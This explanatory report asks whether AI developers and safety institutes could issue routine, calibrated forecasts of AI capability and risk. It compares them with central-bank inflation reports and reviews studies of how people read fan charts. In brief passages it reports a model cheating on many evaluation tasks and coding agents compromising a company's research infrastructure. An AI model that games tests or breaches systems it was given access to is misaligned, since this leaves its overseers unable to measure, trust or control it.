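# Regular Published Forecasts of AI Capability and Risk, with Stated Uncertainty

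## What a routine forecast is and what an AI version would contain

A routine forecast covers the same quantities in every edition and appears on a fixed schedule. It includes an estimate of how far off it may be, and its issuer later checks it against what happened. Central banks publish forecasts of this kind for inflation, growth and unemployment. Could an AI company or a safety institute do the same for the abilities and dangers of the most advanced AI systems? A safety institute is a government body that tests such systems, like the UK AI Security Institute.

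Much of a forecast's value comes from its being routine. An issuer that must publish every quarter cannot wait for a convenient time, and readers can compare each edition with the last.

### An inflation report in plain terms

The Bank of England published its *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) in February, April, July and November. The November edition's central path puts UK inflation at 4.0% at the end of 2027, 2.0% a year later and 1.8% at the end of 2029. The July forecast of 2.1% appears in brackets beside the 4.0%, so readers can see that the Bank has almost doubled its forecast. The Bank attributes the change to a sharp rise in energy prices after July, with wholesale gas for future delivery up by around 65%. It also reports that inflation in September was 0.4 percentage points above its July projection, mainly because motor fuel prices rose when it had expected them to ease.

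The Bank draws shaded bands around the central path to form a fan chart. It sets their width from its past errors, so that outcomes should fall inside the fan 90 times out of 100.

To learn from its old forecasts, the Bank of England grades them more fully in a separate document, the *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), which came out in January. The report follows a recommendation by Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, that staff highlight large errors and their sources.

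### Bands, misses and conditions

Suppose a safety institute announces in January that the best public AI model will score 60 on a certain test by December. That is a point forecast, a single value with no statement of how far off it may be. Readers can't tell from it whether a score of 52 would be surprising. If the institute adds that the score has a 90% chance of falling between 50 and 70, it has given an error band.

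If the institute publishes ten such 90% bands, for ten different quantities, it should expect one miss. If the bands are calibrated, meaning that they contain about 90% of outcomes, and the misses are independent, the chance of no misses is 35%, of one miss 39%, of two 19%, and of three or more 7%. If the forecaster is overconfident and the bands really contain only 70% of outcomes, the chance of three or more misses rises to 62%. Three misses would therefore give the institute grounds to suspect that its bands were too narrow, though ten outcomes are too few to settle the question.

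This calculation depends heavily on the forecasts being independent. If one new training method raises all ten scores, the misses occur together, and readers learn little more from ten forecasts than from one. Calibration is also not enough by itself, because an issuer can avoid nearly every miss by drawing bands too wide to be useful.

A conditional forecast applies only if its stated assumptions hold. For example, a forecaster might predict that the score will reach 60 if spending on computing keeps growing at this year's rate. If spending collapses, nobody can fairly count the forecast as a miss. The Bank of England's November forecast is likewise conditional on its interest rate following the course that financial markets expect, reaching 4.9% at the end of 2027.

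A scenario describes how events could unfold under chosen assumptions, often with no probability attached. The November edition has two. In one, energy prices jump again and inflation is 5.5% at the end of 2027; in the other, demand weakens and inflation is 3.6%. VoxEU's *Should central banks abandon single point forecasts?* argues for publishing scenarios instead of point forecasts, while granting that point forecasts are easy to understand and check. For AI, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) likewise advises governments to use forecasts mainly to build scenarios and to prepare for those that are plausible and serious. This is sensible advice for planners, but no outcome can count against a scenario that has no probability, so the issuer of a report made only of such scenarios could not grade its accuracy.

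### The time horizon and its doubling time

An AI report needs a quantity to forecast. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) proposed the best-known candidate, the time horizon. This is the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time the task takes human experts.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. An AI system then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve that shows how the AI's chance of success falls as the human time grows, and finds the human time at which that chance is 50%.

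Many people misunderstand the name. The two hours in a two-hour horizon are the time a person needs for the task, and the system usually finishes several times faster. The even chance of success is an average across tasks of that length, not the chance on each one. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

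If the horizon grows exponentially, it follows

H(t) = H0 × 2^(t/d)

where H0 is the horizon at the start, t is the time that has passed, and d is the doubling time, in which the horizon doubles. With a horizon of 2 hours and a doubling time of 120 days, 360 days bring three doublings and a horizon of 16 hours.

The result depends heavily on d, and forecasting begins with choosing its value. When METR re-estimated its figures on a larger set of tasks, it found a doubling time of 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. It also estimated a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from November 2025. Starting from there, the formula gives a horizon one year later of about 19 hours at the slowest rate, 37 hours at the middle rate and a little over 90 hours at the fastest.

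### Five things that people confuse

Public discussion of AI progress often runs the following together.

- A measurement describes a system that already exists. The 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 is one, and it comes with an interval of 170 to 729 minutes. That interval reflects the limits of the test and has nothing to do with the future.
- A fitted trend is a line through past measurements, such as a doubling every 131 days. Extending the line takes no view on whether the causes behind it will last.
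- A forecast is a claim about the future that somebody stands behind, and it may depart from the trend. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives a clear case. The long-run trend implied a horizon of somewhat less than 20 hours by the end of 2026. Recent growth looked as if it might be faster, so the forecaster chose a median of 24 hours, with a 60% band from about 15 to 40.
- A target is what somebody is trying to bring about. The Bank of England's target for inflation is 2%, and its forecast for the end of 2027 is twice that. A company that promises a certain AI system by a certain date has likewise announced a target, and may privately expect to miss it.
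- A scenario works out what would follow from chosen assumptions, for example that a war cuts off the supply of advanced chips and the doubling time stretches to two years.

A measurement's interval is especially easy to mistake for a forecast band, because both appear as shading on a chart and can be similar in size. The top of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 is 4.3 times the bottom, a gap of about two doublings, or roughly nine months of progress at one doubling every 131 days. A forecast band has to include both this uncertainty about the starting point and the uncertainty about growth.

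### A possible AI edition

An AI report could include two or three measures of capability, counts of incidents, and dates for crossing named danger thresholds. The entries in this table are invented, and the previous edition's figures are in brackets, as in the Bank's tables.

| Quantity | Invented entry | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 50% time horizon of the best public model, six months ahead | 60 hours (45); 90% band 30 to 120 | New measurement on the same tasks |
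| Speed-up of the company's research due to AI, six months ahead | 2.2 times (1.9); 90% band 1.4 to 3.5 | Outside assessor with internal access |
| Serious incidents per million agent tasks, next quarter | 4 (5); 90% band 1 to 9 | Incident log with a fixed definition |
| First model to pass a named test of help with biological weapons | 10% by June 2027, 50% by December 2028 (June 2029) | The same test on every new model |

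An AI forecast would include the research speed-up because Sarma and colleagues regard it as the leading indicator most relevant to sudden gains in capability. The speed-up is also hard to observe. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on unusual access to the company. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports the assessment's finding that AI might be doubling the speed of progress at Anthropic.

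Incidents are a natural second subject, since METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* already calls for an analysis of each developer's internal incidents. The table uses a rate because a raw count rises with use and would mislead. Even a rate is flawed, because a company that watches its systems more closely will find more incidents.

Some developers name in advance the capabilities that would pose intolerable risk without adequate safeguards, according to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. One example is the ability to help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. A forecast would give the probability of AI reaching each of these thresholds by particular dates.

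Such a report would also need conditional forecasts. Sarma and colleagues observe that decision-makers have made little use of forecasts, partly because a 20% chance on its own does not show whether any action would change it. An institute could address this by publishing the incident forecast twice, once assuming current monitoring rules and once assuming stricter ones.

### Where AI differs from inflation

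Inflation has an agreed index, which a statistics office calculates by pricing a basket of goods, so everybody argues about the same number. AI has several measures, and Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that none has equal steps in the way that degrees Celsius do. Test scores can show that one model is better than another, but not by how much. For example, Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fitted a more flexible curve to data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that tasks hardly get harder for AI as the time they take humans rises from about 2 minutes to 30. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

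Estimates of when AI progress accelerated, and by how much, also depend on the measure used. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports a 90% acceleration in April 2024 on Epoch's own index and a 40% acceleration in October 2024 on METR's.

The same measure can give very different results depending on how it is scored. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on many tasks. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the model's time horizon was about 11.3 hours if cheating attempts counted as failures and over 270 hours if they counted as successes. METR (2026) attributed the gap to how it detected and treated cheating, and it endorsed neither figure. A forecast of 40 hours, with a range of 20 to 80, would have been too high under the first scoring rule and too low under the second.

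Estimates of growth rates look more reliable than estimates of levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that doubling times moved by less than 10%, while a large systematic error in the completion times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. But growth rates also depend on the choice of tasks. When METR changed its tasks, its estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. The tasks have to keep changing because models outgrow them, and *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

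Economic statistics are revised too. In September 2026 the UK statistics office roughly doubled its estimate of growth in output per hour since 2009, from about 0.5% a year to nearly 1%. The Bank's fan chart for growth allows for such revisions. An AI forecaster could also allow for them, provided it stated in advance which version of the measure and which rule on cheating would decide the outcome.

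The short record is a harder problem to solve. The Bank can set its bands from forecast errors going back to 2004. METR's re-estimated series had 14 models, and only five of its 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more had measured human times. With so little data, small corrections matter. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) shows that fixing one statistical mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%. There are also few past AI forecasts with known outcomes to judge calibration by. A new issuer could build up a record, but AI would advance quickly in the meantime. If the horizon doubled every 131 days, it would grow about sevenfold before the first year-ahead forecast could be checked.

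Finally, an AI company partly controls the outcome it forecasts. It chooses when to release its models, so it could make its own forecast about the best public model come true or fail by moving a release date. The blogger thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, describes an unreleased Anthropic model that scored 62.8% on a test of how well it could substitute for the company's researchers, compared with 54.8% for an earlier model. A forecast limited to public models would have missed that rise. The company also controls much of the evidence. In its assessment of research speed-up, METR disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

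Central banks also influence the inflation they forecast, but they do so publicly, with a published target, and after a delay that studies estimate at nine months to four years. The Bank of England also bases its forecast on the interest rates that markets expect, which keeps the forecast separate from its own plans. An AI company could do something similar by stating the release dates and computing budget that its forecast assumes. A safety institute has no releases to schedule, but it would depend on the companies for access to their unreleased models.

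## What AI companies and safety institutes publish now

AI companies and safety institutes publish a good deal about how capable current AI systems are, some of it at regular intervals. They have the best access to advanced systems, but very little of what they publish is a forecast. Most numerical forecasts come from outsiders, who have to work with whatever the companies release.

### The UK institute's trends report

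The AI Security Institute published its *Frontier AI Trends Report* on 18 December 2025. The institute had tested more than 30 systems since November 2023, but until then it had shared its results mainly within government and with AI companies, according to its *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*.

The institute measures AI models' skill in cybersecurity, chemistry and biology, their ability to work without supervision, the strength of their safeguards, and some of their effects on society. One series tracks software tasks that would take a person at least an hour. The best models completed fewer than 5% of them in late 2023 and over 40% by mid-2025. In another series, the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles roughly every eight months.

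Many of the charts have error bars, which the institute calculates from the spread of results across tasks. Each model normally attempts each task ten times to get a success rate for that task. The institute then divides the standard deviation of these rates by the square root of the number of tasks to get the standard error. If a model averages 50% on 100 tasks and its success rates have a standard deviation of 40 percentage points, the standard error is 40/√100, or 4 points. This indicates how much the average might have differed on another set of similar tasks, so the error bars show uncertainty in a measurement, not in a forecast.

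The institute warns that its report "should not be read as a forecast". Its strongest claim about the future is that the trend could plausibly lead, in the coming years, to AI that matches people at most mental work, but it gives no probability or date for this. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) lists informing policy decisions among the report's uses, yet officials who want to know where the trends are heading have to extrapolate them themselves.

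The AI Security Institute's December 2025 report was the first edition, so it had no earlier edition to grade. The institute aims to publish regular editions but has not said how often, and in October 2026 its website still linked to that report. It has published shorter posts in the meantime, and in one it found that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends on cyber tasks. The institute had made no forecast, so it had no forecasting error to investigate.

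The report is public, but outsiders can't reproduce much of it because the institute leaves out the names of individual models and withholds the details of its most sensitive tests. An outside forecaster could predict the next point on one of the report's trend lines, but would depend on the institute to announce the result.

### Anthropic's Risk Reports

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. The policy commits the company to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. Anthropic must also publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed publicly.

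The window of three to six months is looser than a central bank's calendar, because Anthropic can choose when to publish within it. Anthropic has a practical reason for this flexibility. An earlier version of the policy required tests every three months, and the company once finished three days late (Anthropic, 2026). It then moved to six months because it found that the shorter interval led its teams to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. A quarterly AI forecast would put the same pressure on the people who supply its measurements.

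Each report must describe the main threats, the evidence about what the models can do, and the safeguards, then assess the remaining risk and explain whether the benefits justify it. The August 2026 edition runs to 186 pages, according to SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026). Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its case on misalignment (the danger that a model pursues goals its developers did not intend) into numbered claims. Anthropic considers it "unlikely" that its models have strong hidden capabilities, and "very unlikely" that they have severe, pervasive misalignment that it has failed to notice. It calls some of the supporting claims "somewhat unlikely". Nobody can score these phrases for accuracy without first agreeing on the probability each one represents. The policy does not require any numbers, although Anthropic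 says the reports "quantify risk".

The policy requires very little forecasting. Under the heading "Looking forward", Anthropic must outline how it plans to keep monitoring and reducing the risks. In the August report, the chapter on misalignment begins on page 17, and its "Looking forward" section, which starts on page 74, is less than two pages long.

From October 2024, Anthropic's policy required informal estimates of how larger models and new research would affect capabilities. Anthropic admitted at the time that its methods could not support confident predictions, but said that quantitative predictions might become necessary. Version 3.4 no longer includes the requirement.

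One part of the current policy still depends on a forecast. A model crosses the threshold for automated research if, among other conditions, Anthropic observes or *expects* AI progress at double its earlier pace, plausibly because AI is doing the research. In Anthropic's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a year, a ninefold gain overall. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' gains, or 9 × 9 = 81-fold. Anthropic has to judge whether such a year is coming, but the policy does not require it to publish that judgement as a probability or a date.

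In each Risk Report, Anthropic must also review the previous one. It has to explain where its safeguards departed from what it had described, and whether its decisions to use new models internally still look reasonable given what it has since learned. It must list the safety goals it changed or missed. These rules cover the company's conduct, and the policy does not require Anthropic to check whether the earlier risk assessments were accurate.

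In August Anthropic went beyond that minimum. *Anthropic Risk Report* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the company downgraded its February verdict and disclosed that its bioweapons filters had been off for 133 million exchanges with contractors. SC Media adds that Anthropic raised one risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent security incidents. Such revisions are valuable because readers learn that the company has changed its mind and why. The ratings are still hard to grade, because an incident can occur even when a "very low" rating was correct.

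The closest thing to a graded forecast is in a companion document, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets dated goals for Anthropic's own work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records a February 2026 goal to build an internal method for finding ways around its safeguards that would do at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. Anthropic had "moderate confidence" of meeting the target date of 1 January 2027, and it finished on 6 October 2026. The goal has a date, a degree of confidence and a recorded result, but it is more a target than a forecast because it concerns what the company itself will do. If Anthropic gave each goal a probability, readers could eventually check its calibration.

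Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports with some passages removed and promises to disclose each removal. At least 200 employees see the full text. An outside review is required only if the report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and the removals prevent readers from judging the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can also request a review.

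### OpenAI's figures on its own research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, tracks how much the company's researchers rely on coding agents, which are AI systems that write software and run experiments with little supervision. By mid-August, the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers. Across the research organisation, agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour, up from less than one before June.

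OpenAI used an AI classifier to estimate how often agents succeed at the tasks researchers give them. It sorted the tasks by how long a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but a person stepped in at least once during more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. OpenAI calls its measurements preliminary and says some are hard to interpret. For example, researchers ran more experiments than ever, but they also had much more computing power.

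OpenAI published the second edition of *Research acceleration* (2026) on 18 November, with sections on inputs, process and outputs. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises the figures. Agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help in October, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Success varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. Median daily use reached $2,400, up 62% from September.

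These numbers are closer than any others to the data a routine forecast would need, because they describe work inside a leading company and have appeared twice in eleven weeks. But the two editions are hard to combine into one series. OpenAI used an updated method for the November comparison and cautioned that researchers may have changed the kinds of task they delegate. The rise from 23% to 46% could reflect better agents, easier tasks or both.

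The press can easily misread such figures. TechRadar's summary of its article on the November results, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), said that agents failed 75% of the complex coding tasks. OpenAI's 25% success rate counted only tasks completed without human help, so the other 75% may include tasks that succeeded after a person stepped in.

The September report also shows how a company's own decisions can change what it measures. On 20 July OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down part of its training system. In August it placed further restrictions on its Astra model. In the following week, the computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% within the work OpenAI analysed. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the loss. A June forecast of Astra training would have had to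 be conditional on the safety restrictions in force.

OpenAI's public statements about future AI are mainly dated targets, such as building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September it announced that, by its own measurements, it had met an earlier target of building an automated "research intern". The company wants governments to require AI developers to publicly track their progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the building of better AI. It gave no date for its next report.

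Other developers have begun to release similar data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) credits Google with following OpenAI's example and criticises Anthropic for publishing less detail. Naam uses the OpenAI and Google data to argue that influential forecasts greatly overstate how long a task AI can handle in real research. Nobody outside the companies could have tested this argument before the data appeared.

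### The International AI Safety Report

Governments also share a review of the evidence, the International AI Safety Report. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, with advice from a panel representing 30 countries, the United Nations, the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Full editions were published in January 2025 and February 2026, with two shorter updates in between. The *Second Key Update* (2025) covers technical safeguards and risk management.

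The report summarises other people's research and describes in words how strong the evidence is and where experts disagree. The 2026 edition uses four OECD scenarios for AI progress to 2030, in which it stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. The scenarios cover a very wide range of outcomes and have no probabilities attached, so later editions cannot grade them.

### What the law requires

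The European Union comes closest to requiring forecasts. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. For the most serious risks, a signatory defines tiers of increasing danger, often in terms of what a model can do. It must then estimate when it will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of its models has reached.

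Under the Code, a company may give its estimate as a range of dates or a full probability distribution, and it may draw on surveys and pooled forecasts. It must explain its assumptions and uncertainties. For example, a company whose models have reached the second tier might put the chance of reaching the third at 20% by the end of 2027 and 60% by the end of 2028. That would be a forecast with stated uncertainty, similar to the threshold dates in the invented AI edition above.

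Each company includes its estimates in a safety framework, which it sends to the EU's AI Office and reassesses at least once a year. The public has no general right to see the estimates. Signatories publish a summary of the framework only so far as is necessary to assess or reduce the risks, and they may remove sensitive material. The Code also doesn't require them to score their earlier dates, so outsiders have little way to learn how far to trust the forecasts.

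California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires more frequent reports but no forecasts. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule they choose, large developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of advanced models. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law, but the public can read other documents that SB 53 requires, including each developer's safety framework and a report on each new model.

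Anthropic notes in its scaling policy that it handles SB 53's definitions of catastrophic risk in separate compliance documents. Its public Risk Reports and its confidential summaries for California may therefore differ in what they cover.

### Regular forecasts by outsiders

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit best known for the scenario *AI 2027*, publishes quarterly updates on when its members expect milestones such as the full automation of coding. Naam also links to an extra update labelled "Q3.5". The updates give median dates for the same milestones and explain what changed, much as an inflation report explains revisions to its forecasts. The group has also graded the predictions that *AI 2027* made for 2025. But the milestones are years away, so for now readers can see only how the forecasts move, which is weak evidence of whether they are right.

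The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of several hundred specialists, along with people who have a strong record in forecasting competitions and members of the public. Participants give probabilities and ranges for measurable outcomes. The institute publishes the results, and it plans to continue the survey for three years and compare the answers with events. Much of the questionnaire changes each month, so readers cannot follow every quantity over time. Few participants have access to unreleased models.

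Epoch AI updates its data on models, computing power and test scores throughout the year. It often publishes statistical ranges and sometimes projects trends forward, as in a long study of what AI might look like in 2030. It publishes these projections as separate studies, with no fixed schedule. METR has moved towards publishing measurements quarterly, with a capability update for the fourth quarter of 2026.

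Investors have been grading their AI forecasts the longest. *The State of AI Report 2026* (Benaich, 2026) introduces the ninth annual edition of a review that makes predictions each year and later grades them. One correct prediction was that the chipmaker NVIDIA would fail to buy its rival Arm. Most of the predictions are about single events and have no probabilities, and new ones replace them every year. Readers can count the correct predictions but can't tell whether the forecasters were more confident in those than in the ones they got wrong.

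### The publications compared

| Publication | Content | Schedule | Looks ahead | Uncertainty | Grades earlier statements | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank of England's inflation report | Inflation, growth, unemployment | Four times a year | Three years, in numbers | Fan chart with 90% band | Yes, with a separate evaluation | Yes |
| AI Security Institute: trends report | Test results, safeguards, social effects | One edition; more intended | No | Error bars on measurements | No earlier edition | Yes, models unnamed |
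| Anthropic: Risk Reports | Threats, capabilities, safeguards | Every 3 to 6 months | Plans only | Mostly in words | Reviews conduct and decisions | Yes, with removals |
| Anthropic: safety roadmap | The company's own safety goals | Updated as goals change | Dated targets | In words | Yes, met or missed | Yes, with removals |
| OpenAI: research acceleration | Use and success of AI in research | Two in 2026; no next date | Dated targets | Caveats on method | Announces targets met | Yes |
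| International AI Safety Report | Review of published evidence | Roughly yearly, plus updates | Scenarios to 2030 | In words | No | Yes |
| EU Code of Practice | Dates for reaching higher risk tiers | Reassessed at least yearly | Yes | Ranges or probabilities allowed | Not required | Summary at most |
| California's SB 53 | Summaries of risk from internal use | Every 3 months or as agreed | Not required | Not specified | Not required | No |
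| AI Futures Project | Dates for AI milestones | Quarterly | Yes | Medians and model ranges | Yes, for *AI 2027* | Yes |
| Forecasting Research Institute's panel | Expert forecasts on many questions | Monthly | Yes | Probabilities and ranges | Planned as events occur | Yes |
| Epoch AI | Capability, computing and other trends | Continual | Sometimes | Often, as ranges | No fixed practice | Yes |
| Benaich: State of AI | Review of the year, with predictions | Yearly | One year | Mostly none | Yes | Yes |

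### What is missing

Only the first row of the table has every element of a routine forecast. Several of the AI publications have most of these elements, but no AI company or safety institute publishes a numerical forecast, with an error band, of a quantity that it will measure again by a known date. Outside forecasters publish numbers and check them, but they cannot see the unreleased models or internal data that would most help them forecast the next six months.

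OpenAI could fill part of this gap by adding one line to its existing report that forecasts the share of two-to-four-hour tasks its agents will complete alone. That share rose by 23 percentage points in the seven months from March to October, and a linear extrapolation gives about 56% in January 2027. Outsiders can make the same calculation, but they don't know which models OpenAI's researchers will have by then, how much computing power they will get or what restrictions may apply. Only OpenAI could therefore say with much authority whether 56% is too high or too low and how wide the uncertainty range should be.

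For the result to be a fair test, the company would also have to keep its method fixed, or publish figures under both the old and new methods when it changed them. None of the companies has promised to do this or published a counterpart to the Bank of England's evaluation report. Anthropic's review of past Risk Reports could become one if the company started recording predictions specific enough to be proven wrong.

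## Experiments on whether people can read error bands

An AI company that published a forecast with an error band would need its readers to understand the band. Researchers have tested whether people can do this, mostly with forecasts of inflation, hurricanes, ice and disease. In the most relevant experiment, about half of the participants from the public could read a probability from a fan chart. Other studies find that many people mistake the edge of a shaded area for a limit. Charts of AI progress are even harder to read because they usually need a logarithmic scale.

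### One inflation forecast in six formats

McMahon, Naylor and colleagues (2026), in *Anchors aweigh?*, a Bank of England working paper, compared several ways of drawing a forecast. (The paper's second part tests how people react when a forecast misses.) They showed forecasts for invented economies to 300 members of the UK public and 75 experts, who included central bank staff, financial journalists and doctoral students in economics. The forecasts came in six formats:

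- a point forecast, drawn as a single line
- a fan chart with 70% and 90% bands
- a range, with dotted lines around the outcomes that had a 99% chance
- a box-and-whisker plot, in which a box covers 50% of outcomes and thin lines, the whiskers, extend this to 99%
- a dot plot, with one dot for each of nine forecasters
- a speedometer, with a dial for each future period and probabilities printed beside its coloured segments

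Participants saw several formats in random order, each showing a different economy so that they could not reuse an answer from an earlier chart. About 150 members of the public and 40 experts judged each format. Every chart had a short explanatory caption, and participants earned a bonus for correct answers.

There were six questions. The first asked how easy the chart was to understand, from 1 (very difficult) to 7 (very easy). The second asked how much uncertainty it showed, from 1 to 5, with "can't tell" as an option. The other four had correct answers:

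- What is the most likely value in the first forecast period?
- Will inflation "definitely" rise, fall or stay the same, or is it only "most likely" to?
- Are outcomes close to the forecast more likely than outcomes further away?
- How likely is inflation to fall within a given range in the third period?

The table shows the results for the public, adjusted for differences between participants and for the order of the charts.

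| Format | Ease (1 to 7) | Central value correct | Chose "most likely" | Knew nearer outcomes are likelier | Probability of range correct | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point forecast | 5.2 | 80% | 70% | 54% | 0% | 0.61 |
| Fan chart | 4.4 | 79% | 68% | 68% | 50% | 0.71 |
| Range | 4.0 | 81% | 68% | 60% | 17% | 0.64 |
| Dot plot | 4.2 | 78% | 61% | 60% | Under 1% | 0.59 |
| Box and whisker | 3.9 | 74% | 74% | 59% | 42% | 0.66 |
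| Speedometer | 3.5 | 86% | 75% | 65% | 42% | 0.73 |

About 80% of the public found the central value whatever the format, and the differences between formats were not statistically significant. An issuer can therefore add an error band without making the central value harder to find.

The formats differed most on the probability question. With a fan chart, half of the public and 80% of the experts answered it correctly. With the plain range, about 17% of the public did, the same as if they had chosen at random among the six probabilities offered.

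Answers about point forecasts scored zero even when they were correct. A point forecast contains no probabilities, so the right answer was that the chart did not give enough information. Nearly all the experts gave this answer. Over three-quarters of the public instead gave a specific probability that was not in the chart.

Answers to the question about how much uncertainty the chart showed support the same conclusion. Half of the public correctly said they couldn't tell from a point forecast, and the other half thought it showed little uncertainty. Many people also saw little uncertainty in the dot plot, which shows only how much forecasters disagree. If nine AI forecasters all expected the same date, their dots would form a tight cluster, even if each of them was very unsure.

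Fan charts did not help with every question. People who saw one were no more likely than people who saw a point forecast to choose "most likely" over "definitely", and nearly a third got this question wrong.

### Why the fan chart came out ahead

McMahon and colleagues conclude that fan charts performed best overall, but the speedometer's combined score is slightly higher. This score is a weighted average of the result for the central value and the mean result for the three questions about uncertainty. With equal weights, the fan chart scores (0.792 + 0.621) / 2 = 0.71 and the speedometer scores (0.859 + 0.607) / 2 = 0.73. The speedometer also scores higher under the paper's two other weightings.

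Its lead comes entirely from answers about the central value, on which the formats did not differ significantly. The fan chart is marginally ahead on the three uncertainty questions. The two are therefore about equally accurate, and the conclusion in favor of fan charts is based partly on how people felt about them. The public found the speedometer the hardest format to understand. Experts gave it an average of 3.4 for ease and every other format 5.3 or higher. The paper's tables label this answer "Liked?", although the question was about ease.

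The study's public registration, McMahon (2025), in *Understanding Uncertainty*, lists self-reported understanding among the main outcomes but gives no rule for weighing it against accuracy. Another reason to prefer the fan chart for AI is that it shows past values, so readers can compare the forecast with the trend, whereas the speedometer shows only the future.

Ordinary readers would probably do worse than these participants, who had captions and a bonus for correct answers. The members of the public in the sample were also practised, having completed about 1,800 earlier surveys on average. Outside an experiment, many people may not look at the chart at all. Ben Bernanke's review of the Bank's forecasting found that the public gave fan charts little attention.

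The survey also included charts of scenarios, but the July version of the paper leaves out the results for them. Those results would be useful for the conditional forecasts in an AI report.

### Treating the edge of the band as a limit

Readers often overlook that one outcome in ten should fall outside a 90% band. The best-known case is the "cone of uncertainty", the shaded area that the US National Hurricane Center draws around a storm's forecast track. The agency bases the cone's width on its forecast errors over the previous five years, so that the cone covers about 67% of possible storm positions (Henson, 2026, *Check out the brand-new hurricane ‘cone of uncertainty’ graphics arriving this season*). The storm's center should therefore fall outside the cone about a third of the time.

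In 2019, Evans, Broad and colleagues surveyed 2,847 residents of Florida, a state that hurricanes hit often, for *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Evaluate Public Comprehension of the “Cone of Uncertainty”*. When asked whether the cone shows all possible paths of the storm's centre, 48% wrongly answered that it does. Guessing would give a 50% error rate on any single true-or-false question, so the survey can't separate people who firmly believed this from people who had no idea. Only 18% answered all four true-or-false questions about the cone correctly. Better-educated respondents gave fewer correct answers about the graphic as a whole.

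Experiments suggest that people misread the forecast cone partly because of its drawn edge. Medical Xpress (2021) describes a series of experiments in which students decided whether to evacuate a town on a map. Some saw the traditional cone and others saw "zoomies", moving markers that each follow one possible path. The cone produced a "containment effect", in which people treat its boundary as the line between danger and safety. The researchers argue that removing the boundary gives people a more gradual sense of the risk.

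The same error can occur with fan charts. Mulder, Williams and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding representations of uncertainty, an eye-tracking study*, gave 65 students forecasts of ice thickness and asked them to choose a ship for a delivery. A small ship cost £1,000, but the students would lose another £8,000 if the ice was more than a metre thick. A large ship cost £5,000 and could break through thicker ice, so it was cheaper on average if the chance of thick ice was above 50%. The students saw forecasts in which that chance was 30%, 50% or 70%, drawn as fan charts, box plots or "spaghetti" plots, which have one line for each run of a forecasting model.

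The students also had to name the maximum possible thickness. The top of the fan and the top of the box plot's whisker both marked the 90th percentile, so there was a one-in-ten chance of thicker ice and the right answer was above both. With box plots, the students consistently named a value below the top of the whisker. With fan charts, their answers were significantly above the top of the fan only when the chance of thick ice was 30%. In the other two cases, their answers were close to the top of the fan.

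Mulder and colleagues conclude that students largely understood extreme values on the fan chart. Students did better with it than with the box plot, but in two cases out of three they seem to have taken the fan's edge for the maximum. In the group's earlier study of 12 experts and 99 other people, participants did name values beyond the fan.

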